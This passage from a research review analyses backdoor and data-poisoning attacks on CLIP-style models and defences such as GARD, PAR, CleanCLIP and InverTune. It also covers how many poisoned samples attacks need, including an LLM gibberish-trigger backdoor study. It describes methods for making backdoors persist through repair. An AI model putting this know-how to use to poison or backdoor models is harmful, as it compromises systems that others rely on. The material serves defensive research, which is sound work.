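$$\mathcal{L}_{PAR}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}-\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[S_I\le\theta]\,S_I+\mathbf{1}[S_T\le\theta]\,S_T\right)$$

Because of the minus sign, increasing the distance lowers the loss until the distance passes the threshold. After that, only the contrastive loss affects training. The clean pairs rebuild the link between dog photographs and dog captions, but they contain nothing that would rebuild the link between the trigger and bananas.

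With 250,000 clean pairs, PAR reduced the success of an ordinary noise patch from 99.2% to 6.3% and that of a noise overlay from 99.4% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell by about four points. It also did better than CleanCLIP on regular patterns, but the striped patch still succeeded 42.4% of the time and the text watermark 18.1%. Singh and colleagues were also able to run PAR on synthetic pairs from an image generator, which would help a defender who has no trustworthy data. But they planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning already trained models, so their tests do not address the objection from Verma and colleagues.

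CleanerCLIP, another method from 2024, is closer to CleanCLIP but instead changes fine details of the captions' meaning to break the link between trigger and target. In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested it against four triggers on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They report that it lowered average attack success from 98.1% to 19.3% and clean accuracy from 58.3% to 54.0%, but they do not state how much clean data it used.

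These figures for CleanerCLIP deserve little weight. Three of the undefended baselines in the Imagenette comparison exactly match results in *Perturb and Recover*, but two of them are labeled as different attacks. For example, the striped patch's accuracy of 57.6% and success rate of 99.8% are listed under a "physical" trigger. An accuracy below 60% is normal for CLIP on all thousand ImageNet classes but implausibly low on Imagenette's ten easy ones. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore probably took some baselines from experiments on a different test set, which makes it hard to tell what the other columns measure.

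### Finding the trigger or target first

A defender who knew the target class could concentrate on repairing it. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* presents EftCLIP, which tries to identify the class with an object detector. The poisoned CLIP lists labels for an image, and the detector tries to locate each labeled object. If CLIP's top label is "umbrella" and the detector can't find an umbrella, the label is suspect. EftCLIP then fine-tunes the model in the same way as CleanCLIP, on clean data with extra examples of the affected labels.

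On OpenAI's CLIP, EftCLIP left an attack success rate of 13.87% and a clean accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 17% and 57% for CleanCLIP. On a CC3M model, 9.70% of attacks succeeded. EftCLIP used 250,000 fine-tuning pairs for the first model and 100,000 for the second, exactly as many as CleanCLIP, although the paper describes its fine-tuning set as compact. The baseline figures for OpenAI's CLIP are identical to those of Bansal and colleagues, even though the paper's target was "umbrella" instead of "banana", so the researchers probably did not run CleanCLIP on their own poisoned model. With one model per method, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Against WaNet, EftCLIP left an attack success rate of 12.3%, whereas Bansal and colleagues had reported 0.1% for CleanCLIP.

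EftCLIP also requires the defender to have some triggered images to find the target, because CLIP detects a non-existent umbrella only when the image carries the trigger. In the detection test, the researchers added the trigger to 500 or 1,000 images themselves and flagged 87% to 90% of them. They do not report how many ordinary images the method would flag by mistake.

Other methods use only clean images to search for the trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and takes the most anomalous one as the likely backdoor. It then fine-tunes the model on images that carry the reconstructed trigger, with their true labels. This fine-tuning used a small labelled dataset for the task and brought attack success below 10% in prompt-tuned models.

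InverTune (2026) first looks for the backdoor's target class. It searches for a patch that disturbs the model's predictions across many images, and takes the class that the model then predicts most often as the target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and adjusts the parts of the network that respond to it. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested InverTune with 50,000 clean ImageNet images against six attacks on OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder. After InverTune was applied, five of the attacks had success rates between 0.5% and 9.9%. The sixth, BadVision, whose trigger is a faint optimised pattern over the whole image, still succeeded 55.7% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 4.3 points.

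InverTune had identified the wrong target, "maraca" instead of "mushroom". To check that this was why the repair had failed, Wang and colleagues took an attack that InverTune could defend against and changed its trigger from a local patch to a whole-image pattern. InverTune then identified "screen" instead of "banana", and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time after the repair. When they gave InverTune the correct target, the rate fell to 3.5%. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but this last comparison is convincing because they changed only the target label.

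### Repairing weak spots without finding the trigger

The rival method, GARD, searches for small changes to a clean image that shift its embedding as far as possible, then trains the model to ignore them. It does not try to identify the target. For each image, it finds one change that alters every pixel slightly and another that replaces a 32-by-32-pixel square in the centre. Wang and colleagues found that these searches tend to uncover the backdoor. In a model poisoned with BadVision, the whole-image change raised the probability of the hidden target by 31 points on average, and the square raised it by almost nothing. In a model with an optimised patch trigger, the square raised it by 3.4 points and the whole-image change by 0.1.

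Training alternates between finding these changes and repairing their effects. If $I_j^{g}$ and $I_j^{p}$ are the embeddings of the two altered versions and $\bar I_j$ is the embedding of the unaltered image, which GARD holds fixed as a reference, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GARD}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\frac{0.8}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\left(1-\langle I_j^{g},\bar I_j\rangle\right)+\left(1-\langle I_j^{p},\bar I_j\rangle\right)\right]$$

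Using 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, GARD reduced the success rates of all six attacks to below 1% on both a ViT-B/32 and a ResNet-50. Both the square and the whole-image change are necessary. Without the square, the optimised patch still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and without the whole-image change, BadVision succeeded 36.6% of the time. Two attacks that Wang and colleagues designed to resist GARD also ended below 1%.

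GARD's effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Accuracy changed by −2.5 to +0.4 points on the transformer and by −6.2 to +2.8 points on the ResNet-50. But GARD fine-tunes on ImageNet photographs captioned "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the researchers also measured accuracy on ImageNet. That favours GARD, because fine-tuning on those photographs with the contrastive loss alone raised the accuracy of two poisoned models by about two points. In a test on image-text retrieval, where GARD used ordinary captions, clean performance fell by 2 to 8 points and attack success ranged from 0.01% to 2.6%.

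GARD's main practical advantage is that it needs little data. When Wang and colleagues gave CleanCLIP and PAR the 20,000 photographs GARD uses, the patch attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against both. With 500,000 pairs from CC3M, it succeeded 31% of the time against CleanCLIP and 41% against PAR. If these runs also lasted ten epochs, the smaller set meant 25 times fewer updates, so this comparison has the same flaw as the CleanCLIP experiment on data size. GARD needs most of its 20,000 images. With 5,000, BadVision still succeeded 61% of the time. GARD took 43 minutes on one GPU, compared with 215 for CleanCLIP, but it processed 25 times fewer images, so it took about five times as long per image.

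The clean data must contain almost no poisoned images. Wang and colleagues added a few triggered images, labelled as the target class, to the 20,000 and repeated the repair on the model with the optimised patch. One such image raised attack success from 0.8% to 19%, two raised it to 69%, and twenty to 99%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so the defender would see no sign of the failure. A random sample of 20,000 pairs from a web dataset with a poison rate of 0.01% would contain two poisoned pairs on average. A defender should therefore check the images by hand or take them from a source the attacker could not have reached. Leaving out a doubtful class is safer than including it unchecked, because GARD worked just as well (0.03% attack success) after the researchers had removed every image of the target class.

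### Checking images at test time

Users who can't change the model, for instance because they reach it through a company's API, can still inspect each image before trusting its label. BDetCLIP, a detector from 2024, checks for abnormal patterns in an image's similarity to different text prompts. It can reject a triggered image but does not locate the trigger.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy propose CLIPGuard, which tries to paint over the trigger and keep the rest of the image. It divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and records how far the embedding moves. A segmentation model then outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells. CLIPGuard removes each object, fills the gap with plausible background, and checks how much the embedding and its similarity to the predicted labels have changed. If the change is large enough, it keeps the repainted version. The method requires the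 model's embeddings, but not its weights or any clean training data.

On STL-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, CLIPGuard reduced the average success of four attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 90.0% to 84.0%. Part of that loss is expected, because the most sensitive region of an ordinary photograph is often the object itself. Attack success for a blended trigger fell to 6.2%, which is surprising because that trigger covers the whole image and CLIPGuard repaints only parts of it. The researchers poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning images, more than 30 times the 0.3% that Bansal and colleagues used on OpenAI's CLIP, so the tests are weak evidence about the fainter backdoors that an outsider might plant. The method is also slow. With the recommended grid, it took almost a second per Imagenette picture, so one GPU would need eleven days to check a million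 images.

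## How do the defences compare when they face the same attacks?

Published success rates do not show which defence is best, because each team tested its defence on its own models and against attacks it chose. The table lists each team's results for an ordinary patch trigger, except that CLIPGuard's figures are averages over four attacks and CleanCLIP's accuracy is an average over four triggers.

| Defence | When it acts | Trusted data needed | Where the poison was | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
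|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter (DAO) | before the final training run | none | 0.01% of CC3M | 100% → 0% | changed by −1.0 to +0.5 points |
| RoCLIP | during pretraining | none | 0.015% of 1 million pairs | 78% → 0% | 9.6% → 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP | during pretraining | none | 0.05% of CC3M | 100% → 0% | 19.4% → 18.2% |
| CleanCLIP | after training | 100,000 pairs | 0.05% of CC3M | 99.9% → 10.5% | 18.9% → 18.5% |
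| PAR | after training | 250,000 pairs | fine-tuning data of a released CLIP | 99.2% → 6.3% | fell by about 4 points |
| GARD | after training | 20,000 labelled photographs | OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned after its release | 99.9% → 0.1% | 60.0% → 59.4% |
| CLIPGuard | at test time | none | 10% of fine-tuning images | 98.4% → 3.2% | 90.0% → 84.0% (STL-10) |

RoCLIP ties for the lowest remaining attack success rate, and CleanCLIP has the highest. But RoCLIP was tested against only 150 poisoned pairs, which fooled the undefended model 78% of the time, and it cut the model's accuracy by almost a third. CleanCLIP was tested against 1,500 pairs and reduced accuracy very little. RoCLIP and CleanCLIP also suit different users. A team that trains its own model can use the first three defences, whereas someone who downloads a finished model has to choose among the rest. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed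 CLIPGuard for users who lack access to the model's weights or to trusted data, because CLIP is often a frozen component of a larger system.

Studies that test several defences against the same attack are a better basis for comparison. Most were run by people who had built a new attack or a rival defence, so it is worth checking how well they ran other people's methods, for example whether they could reproduce a defence's known result on an ordinary attack before reporting that it fails on a new one.

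### BadCLIP: surviving clean fine-tuning

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data. The attack optimises the patch so that, even before poisoning, the released model represents it much like pictures and descriptions of the target class. Poisoning then changes the model only slightly, so clean fine-tuning has little to reverse.

In the BadCLIP paper, the attacker controls the training process and publishes the resulting model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%) with "banana" as the target. They then ran the CleanCLIP defence themselves, using 100,000 clean pairs from the same dataset. CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch attack from 96.3% to 17.1%, but BadCLIP's only from 98.8% to 89.6%.

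The result for the ordinary patch almost matches the 17% that Bansal and colleagues reported for CleanCLIP on OpenAI's model, which makes the BadCLIP result credible. Clean pairs from another dataset, SBU Captions, hardly helped. BadCLIP still succeeded 87.2% of the time, and clean accuracy fell below 50%.

### BadCLIP++: the same attack made more persistent

*BadCLIP++* has the same lead author as *BadCLIP* and uses the same model, dataset, poison count and poison rate. The attack disguises its trigger as a small QR code and blends the target's description into the original caption. It also adds training terms that help the backdoor persist through later fine-tuning.

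The researchers who designed the attack also ran all the defences. The table shows attack success rates, except in the last row, which shows the accuracy of an unpoisoned model after each defence.

| | No defence | Contrastive fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% | 91.1% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 98.4% | 32.5% | 14.2% | 2.1% | 63.5% | 0.02% |
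| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy of a clean model | 59.7% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 58.3% | 20.9% |

The paper gives an attack success rate for only eight of the nineteen defences it covers, since the others detect poison or backdoors instead of removing them. The rate exceeds 99.90% for four of those eight and is 0.37% for SafeCLIP, which contradicts the abstract's claim that attack success stays above 99.90% under nineteen defences.

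The researchers dismiss SafeCLIP because it left the poisoned model with 15.2% accuracy, too low to be useful. But SafeCLIP lowered accuracy by only about one point in the SafeCLIP paper's tests on CC3M, so the researchers may have applied it in a way that does not suit it. SafeCLIP is designed for pretraining from scratch, while the other models in the comparison must have started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, because they kept most of its accuracy. If the SafeCLIP model also started from those weights, the method's warm-up probably erased much of what the model had learned. If it started from random weights, it had 500,000 pairs to learn from, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP.

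The RoCLIP result fails the check on ordinary attacks, because an ordinary patch still succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 0% in the RoCLIP paper. RoCLIP was also designed for pretraining, so the BadCLIP++ result is weak evidence about a model protected by RoCLIP from the start of pretraining.

Some of the later paper's fine-tuning results appear to come from the earlier BadCLIP paper, and those for the SIG trigger seem to be off by one column. The earlier paper reported a success rate for SIG of 80.38% without a defence and 30.89% after contrastive fine-tuning. The later paper lists 80.38% as the rate after fine-tuning and 30.89% as the rate after CleanCLIP.

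The researchers also tested filters that remove poison before training. The outlier detector from Huang and colleagues caught 78.3% of the pairs with an ordinary patch and 68.4% of the BadCLIP++ pairs. The comparison omits the share of clean pairs the detector flagged, and without it these figures mean little. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues reported conflicting results, and these figures add a third.

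Another filter, PSBD, flagged half of the clean pairs but only 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ pairs, which the paper counts as almost complete evasion. PSBD's flags still separate the two groups, because nearly all the poison was in the half of the data it would have kept, but a defender could not have known this in advance.

### ToxicTextCLIP: poisoned captions

Yao and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, an outsider who can only plant image-text pairs on the web. ToxicTextCLIP generates fluent captions about the attacker's chosen class, with background details that fit it. For a backdoor, it adds a trigger word or sentence to captions about other things and pairs them with images of the target class.

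Yao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models for ten epochs on a million pairs from CC3M and a million from YFCC. For targeted poisoning, they planted 35 captions for each of 24 images, or 840 pairs (0.084%). The word-trigger backdoor used 100 pairs (0.01%). The sentence-trigger backdoor used 50 images, which would make 250 pairs (0.025%) if each had five captions. They ran the defences themselves. The table gives attack success for targeted poisoning and Hit@1 for the backdoors.

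| Attack | Dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | CC3M | 95.8% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Targeted | YFCC | 91.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 54.2% |
| Word trigger | CC3M | 92.7% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 29.7% |
| Word trigger | YFCC | 70.6% | 25.9% | 58.2% | 23.5% |
| Sentence trigger | CC3M | 98.7% | 91.2% | 86.6% | 61.0% |
| Sentence trigger | YFCC | 79.1% | 72.7% | 56.5% | 41.5% |

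Yao and colleagues go too far in writing that their attacks bypass all three defences, because SafeCLIP did best in every row and cut the word trigger's success on CC3M by two thirds. But they do not report clean accuracy after any of the defences, so SafeCLIP may have blocked more of the poison by learning less from captions overall. With its usual settings on a million pairs, SafeCLIP would still be withholding nearly 80% of the captions after ten epochs.

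The defences also did poorly against Yao and colleagues' baseline, a simpler attack that plants existing captions about the wrong class, much as earlier studies had done. On CC3M, 6 of 24 such attacks succeeded against SafeCLIP, compared with none of 64 in tests by SafeCLIP's own researchers. The 95% intervals, 10% to 47% and 0% to 6%, do not overlap. Better captions therefore cannot fully explain why SafeCLIP did worse here. The short training run or the choice of settings may also have contributed.

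ONION, a text defence that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, did not help either. It found only about 3.2% of the captions with the sentence trigger.

### Five defences on the same poisoned models

Wang and colleagues come closest to a common test of defences that act after training. They applied five methods to the same poisoned model for each combination of attack and encoder. In their main comparison, contrastive fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 pairs from CC3M, InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and GARD, their own method, used 20,000. They repeated the comparison on the ViT-B/32 with the same 20,000 photographs for every method. The table gives the success rate of BadCLIP after each defence.

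| Encoder and clean data | Contrastive fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, different data | 89.6% | 77.5% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B/32, same 20,000 photographs | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, different data | 89.7% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 0.03% |

The ranking of the defences depends on the setting. PAR beat InverTune on the ResNet-50, lost to it on the transformer, and did not help with only 20,000 photographs. Testing PAR in just one of these settings could therefore lead to a conclusion that the other results contradict.

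CleanCLIP's result on the ResNet-50 is also far below the 89.6% that Liang and colleagues reported for BadCLIP on the same type of encoder. The two studies roughly agree for an ordinary patch (22.0% and 17.1%), so the gap is related to BadCLIP. Wang and colleagues gave CleanCLIP five times as much clean data, which may help more against a persistent backdoor. Their version of the attack may also have been easier to remove.

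Wang and colleagues report the same clean accuracy, 56.99%, for contrastive fine-tuning on both encoders in the BadCLIP comparison. Its accuracy on the ResNet-50 was about two points lower after the other five attacks, so one of the BadCLIP figures may have been copied into the wrong place, and both need checking.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which introduces a detector called CASCADE, similarly tests rival defences against nine attacks on a ResNet-50 model, running each defence from its official code under the same settings. It poisons 0.5% of the data and cites Bansal and colleagues for this rate, but they used 0.05% for pretraining and 0.3% for fine-tuning. The shared settings do not guarantee that every defence is equally well tuned, since a learning rate that suits one can badly weaken another.

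### When the attacker knows the defence

Most tests of a defence use attacks that existed before it did. In an *adaptive evaluation*, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get around it. If $A$ is the set of attacks available to the attacker, and $D(M_a)$ is the model that results when defence $D$ meets attack $a$, then the number that matters is the worst case:

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \mathrm{ASR}\big(D(M_a)\big)$$

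Any single test gives only a lower bound on this maximum. The table lists attacks that researchers designed with a particular defence or its weaknesses in mind.

| Defence | Who designed the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | BadCLIP's researchers | 89.6% success after defence |
| CleanCLIP | PAR's researchers (striped patch) | 62.3% success after defence |
| InverTune | GARD's researchers (whole-image trigger) | 72.6% success after defence |
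| Outlier filter | its own researchers | detection became slightly easier |
| OTCCLIP | its own researchers | 0% success after defence |
| GARD | its own researchers | 0.01% to 0.76% success after defence |

The attacks by outsiders succeeded, while researchers' attacks on their own defences failed. Later defences may be stronger, but researchers who want their defence to work also have less reason to keep improving an attack on it. Outsiders have more reason to do so, and may publish only the attacks that succeed.

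A failed adaptive attack is evidence for the defence only if the attack was strong. The strength of the adaptive attack on OTCCLIP is unknown, but the attacks by Wang and colleagues succeeded at least 97% of the time on models without GARD. In one version, the attacker simulates GARD's repair by applying two of its updates to a copy of the model every five training steps, and trains the backdoor to survive them. In the other, the attacker tries to suppress the embedding shifts that guide the repair.

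These are serious attempts, but they simulate only a small part of the real repair, which makes ten passes over 20,000 photographs. A backdoor could survive the two simulated updates and still disappear later in the real repair. An independent team with more compute could simulate more of it.

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have been tested against the new attacks ToxicTextCLIP and BadCLIP++. Neither attack was designed around the way these defences swap captions or sort pairs, so the results are not adaptive evaluations of either defence.

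### Do these attackers have too much access?

The attacker in BadCLIP has advantages that an outsider poisoning web data lacks. They optimise the trigger on the model they will attack, control its training, and poison 0.3% of the fine-tuning data. An outsider has to plant image-text pairs on the web before the model exists.

Liang and colleagues reply that their method also works as data poisoning, because it doesn't require any change to ordinary CLIP training. An experiment in the BadCLIP++ paper partly supports this claim. With poisoned data alone, BadCLIP++ succeeded 98.9% of the time without a defence and 81.1% of the time after CleanCLIP. The added training terms raised the success rate after CleanCLIP to 99.98%, so most of the attack's strength against that defence came from the data. However, without control of training, BadCLIP++ was less persistent than the original BadCLIP.

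The attacker does not need the victim's exact weights either. Poison optimised on a ResNet-50 succeeded 98.7% of the time when used against a ViT-B/32.

Both tests still started from a model already trained on clean data, and a backdoor planted after that training can differ from one learned in pretraining. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, an ordinary patch fooled a linear probe on ImageNet only 0.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% in a model that Bansal and colleagues had pretrained on poisoned data. A defence that fails against one kind of backdoor may still work against the other.

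The objection does not apply to someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because that stranger may have all the access that BadCLIP assumes. The results give this user good reason not to rely on CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs. They do not show how well CleanCLIP would repair a large model that acquired its backdoor from poisoned web data.

### What a fair comparison requires

Defences that act after training should start from the same poisoned models and use the same clean data. Defences that act earlier should start from the same poisoned dataset. Some of the poisoned models should have learned their backdoor in pretraining, including models trained with and without an added self-supervised loss.

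Each defence should also get the same amount of tuning, for example twenty trial settings. Evaluators should choose among the settings without using the attack whose results they will report. They could plant a separate backdoor with a different trigger and target, tune every defence on it, and then test each defence once on the reported attack. Before reporting that a defence fails, they should confirm that their implementation reproduces its published result on an ordinary attack.

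One attack success rate and one accuracy figure per defence are often not enough to rank the defences. In tests by Wang and colleagues against an ordinary patch on the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 22.0% and a clean accuracy of 52.7%, InverTune left 5.6% and 51.3%, and PAR left 1.0% and 49.0%. The defences that reduced attack success more also left lower accuracy, so a gentler setting of PAR might match CleanCLIP, or a harsher setting of CleanCLIP might match PAR. Running each defence at several strengths and plotting attack success against clean accuracy would show whether they match.

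GARD did better than all three on both measures, with 0.1% and 53.4%, though measuring accuracy on ImageNet favours it.

Finally, a comparison needs several target classes and several models per attack. Wang and colleagues compare defences on the same models and, in one experiment, with the same data. But they report only one poisoned model for each attack and encoder, and one setting of each rival defence.

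No benchmark or public collection of poisoned CLIP models appears to be standard as of October 2026. A suitable collection may exist, but the comparisons described here do not report using one. BadCLIP++ cites BackdoorBench for its fine-tuning baseline, but that is a general backdoor benchmark from 2022.

A useful collection would take only about 2,400 GPU-hours to pretrain. It would contain 24 models, eight for each of three triggers, all pretrained on CC3M with different seeds and targets. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, one GPU could then run GARD on all 24 models in about 17 hours and CleanCLIP in 86. Testing RoCLIP or SafeCLIP would take far more compute, because each test requires a new pretraining run. It would also require the poisoned dataset, including the images.

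## Do experiments on small datasets predict what happens at web scale?

Most of the attacks and defences described so far involve models trained on 100,000 to 3 million pairs, whereas OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million. To predict from these results what happens at that scale, we need to know whether an attack's success depends on the poison rate or the poison count. The two rise together in a dataset of fixed size, so only experiments that vary the size can separate their effects.

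### Two predictions for 400 million pairs

Suppose 300 poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in CC3M's 3 million. If the rate decides, the attacker needs 0.01% of any dataset, or 40,000 pairs in 400 million. If the count decides, 300 pairs are still enough, and they make up only 0.000075% of the data. The truth may also lie in between. One way to write this is to let the required count $P$ grow as a power of the dataset size $N$:

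$$P(N)=300\left(\frac{N}{3\text{ million}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

| α | Poisoned pairs needed in 400 million |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the count matters) | 300 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,500 |
| 1 (only the rate matters) | 40,000 |

The answer matters to an attacker who buys expired domains and has to use the captions that come with them. Such an attacker may not find 40,000 captions about one class, but Carlini and colleagues found ten classes in LAION-400M with at least 1,000 captions each, which would be more than enough if the attack needed only 300.

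The starting point of 300 depends on the training recipe. Bansal and colleagues got a 95% success rate with only 75 pairs in CC3M, so the two predictions for their recipe would be 75 and 10,000.

### What the small experiments can distinguish

Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to train on larger datasets, so they tested the effect of dataset size by shrinking CC3M. They trained eight models for each size and measured the backdoor z-score. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong at every size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, it was strong up to a million pairs and weaker at 2 and 3 million. They conclude that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as it contains enough poison, which suggests that the number of poisoned pairs determines how strong the attack is.

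The same results fit a fixed rate at least as well. The table gives the poison rate in each of the larger datasets.

| Dataset size | 75 poisoned pairs | 300 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0075% (strong) | 0.03% (strong) |
| 2 million | 0.00375% (weaker) | 0.015% (strong) |
| 3 million | 0.0025% (weaker) | 0.01% (strong) |

The backdoor is strong at poison rates of 0.0075% or more and weaker at 0.00375% or less. If there is a threshold between those rates, 300 poisoned pairs would start to fail in a dataset of somewhere between 4 and 8 million pairs, just beyond the largest in the experiment. The number of poisoned pairs needed can't be strictly constant, because 75 work in a dataset of 1 million pairs but not in one of 3 million. It could still be nearly constant if 75 was barely enough at 1 million.

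The results for the smallest datasets are also weak evidence about attack success. A model trained on 50,000 pairs can barely recognize a banana, but its z-score can still be high because the z-score measures only whether triggered images have similar embeddings.

Bansal and colleagues kept the count at 1,500 poisoned pairs and trained one model on each of three dataset sizes. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with 500,000 pairs, 98.85% with 1.5 million and 99.94% with 3 million. The experiment used so much poison that the constant-count and constant-rate hypotheses both predict success at all three sizes, so the results can't distinguish between them. With the same recipe, poisoning 0.0025% of the pairs was enough for the attack to succeed 95% of the time, and 1,500 poisoned pairs would not fall to that share until the dataset reached 60 million pairs.

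Yao and colleagues did the reverse with their caption attacks, holding the poison rate fixed while the dataset grew. Success rose quickly and then levelled off on both CC3M and YFCC. It should have stayed flat if only the rate mattered, so they took the rise as evidence that the number of poisoned examples determines success. But part of the rise may have come from training for only ten epochs, since a model that sees a small dataset ten times learns little from either the clean or the poisoned examples.

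Their results also show that the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs depends on the dataset, even at a fixed size. With a million pairs from CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs pushed Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80%. With a million pairs from YFCC, whose captions are noisier, reaching that level took 75 poisoned pairs for the word trigger and 250 for the sentence trigger. Comparing a small clean dataset with a large noisy one would therefore mix the effects of size and noise.

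The available evidence at 12 million pairs does not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Huang and colleagues got a 100% success rate with a patch on CC12M, but they kept the poison rate at 0.01%, or about 1,200 pairs if they had the whole dataset. Both hypotheses predict that this works. The birthday-cake trigger in a public CC12M model doesn't distinguish between them either, because the count of 798 cake pictures comes from CC3M.

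### Targeted poisoning in larger datasets

There is slightly more evidence on targeted poisoning, and most of it counts against the idea that an attack needs the same number of poisoned pairs whatever the dataset's size. Carlini and Terzis succeeded half as often with 15 poisoned pairs in YFCC as with 3 in CC3M. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have done better. With 32 attempts on each dataset, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the true success rates were equal.

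The training run on LAION-400M by Carlini and colleagues is the only one described here that poisoned 400 million pairs from the start. With 1,000 altered pairs per picture, 6 of 10 pictures got the intended wrong label. A useful comparison is the simpler attack that Yao and colleagues used as a baseline, because it also relied on existing captions. With 35 captions per picture in a million pairs from CC3M, it succeeded in 15 of 24 attempts, or 62.5%. The LAION attack used 29 times as many pairs per picture, in a dataset 400 times larger, and did about equally well. Taken at face value, this gives

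$$\alpha=\frac{\log(1000/35)}{\log 400}\approx 0.56$$

which is roughly halfway between the two hypotheses. The figure is very rough. The two experiments differed in their captions, target classes and training recipes, and ten pictures in one model cannot pin down a success rate. Still, if 35 captions were enough for 60% at any scale, 1,000 should have succeeded nearly every time.

Backdoor attacks may depend less on dataset size than targeted attacks do. Suppose a targeted attack aims to make the model label one photograph of a dog "basketball". Every ordinary dog photograph with a caption about dogs pulls that photograph's embedding back towards dogs, and a larger dataset has more such photographs. Clean photographs do not contain the patch that triggers a backdoor, so they do less to weaken the model's association between the patch and the attacker's label. This argument is plausible,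 but no experiment has compared the two kinds of attack over the same range of dataset sizes.

### What language models add

The best evidence that poisoning takes a constant number of samples, regardless of dataset size, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish, and trained three models for each combination of model size, data size and poison count. To test whether the trigger made a model write gibberish, they measured how much it raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output.

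The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the required rate fell by a factor of more than 20.

This is limited evidence about dataset size because the larger datasets mostly went to larger models, as is normal in practice. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could hide some of the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues varied dataset size separately from model size only for the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models, which they also trained on half and double the usual amount of text, a fourfold range.

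The numbers of poisoned documents tested were also far apart, so the required number is known only to have stayed between 100 and 250 as the training sets grew from 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). A requirement that grew 2.5-fold over this range would also fit, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.24. For CLIP, the same exponent would turn 300 pairs in 3 million into about 1,000 in 400 million. "Near-constant" therefore leaves room for a threefold increase, but not for the 40,000 pairs that a constant poison rate would imply.

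Souly and colleagues also tested other backdoors and training stages. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo for the same behaviour, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about 17%. They warn that other formulas would fit equally well, so the curve does not justify extrapolating to much larger datasets.

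Some of this should carry over to CLIP-style models, since in both cases the trigger is absent from clean data and larger models usually come with larger datasets. But the training signal differs. A language model learns from predicting every token of gibberish in a poisoned document, which contains at least 400 of them, while a CLIP-style model gets a single match from each poisoned image-text pair, and the effect of that match depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

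The attacks also have different goals. An attack on a language model can succeed if the model writes any gibberish, whereas an attack on CLIP has to move a triggered image closer to "banana" than to 999 other classes. Making a language model switch to German is a more specific goal than gibberish, but it still doesn't require the model to pick one answer from a thousand. The number 250 therefore doesn't apply directly to CLIP, though the number of poisoned examples needed may also grow slowly there.

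### How both hypotheses could be right

A simple model of learning and forgetting produces both answers. Suppose each exposure to a poisoned pair strengthens the backdoor by an amount $a$, and each clean pair weakens it by a small fraction $\delta$. With $P$ poisoned pairs spread evenly among $N$, and $E$ epochs of training, the strength at the end is roughly

$$s=\frac{aP}{\delta N}\left(1-e^{-\delta NE}\right)$$

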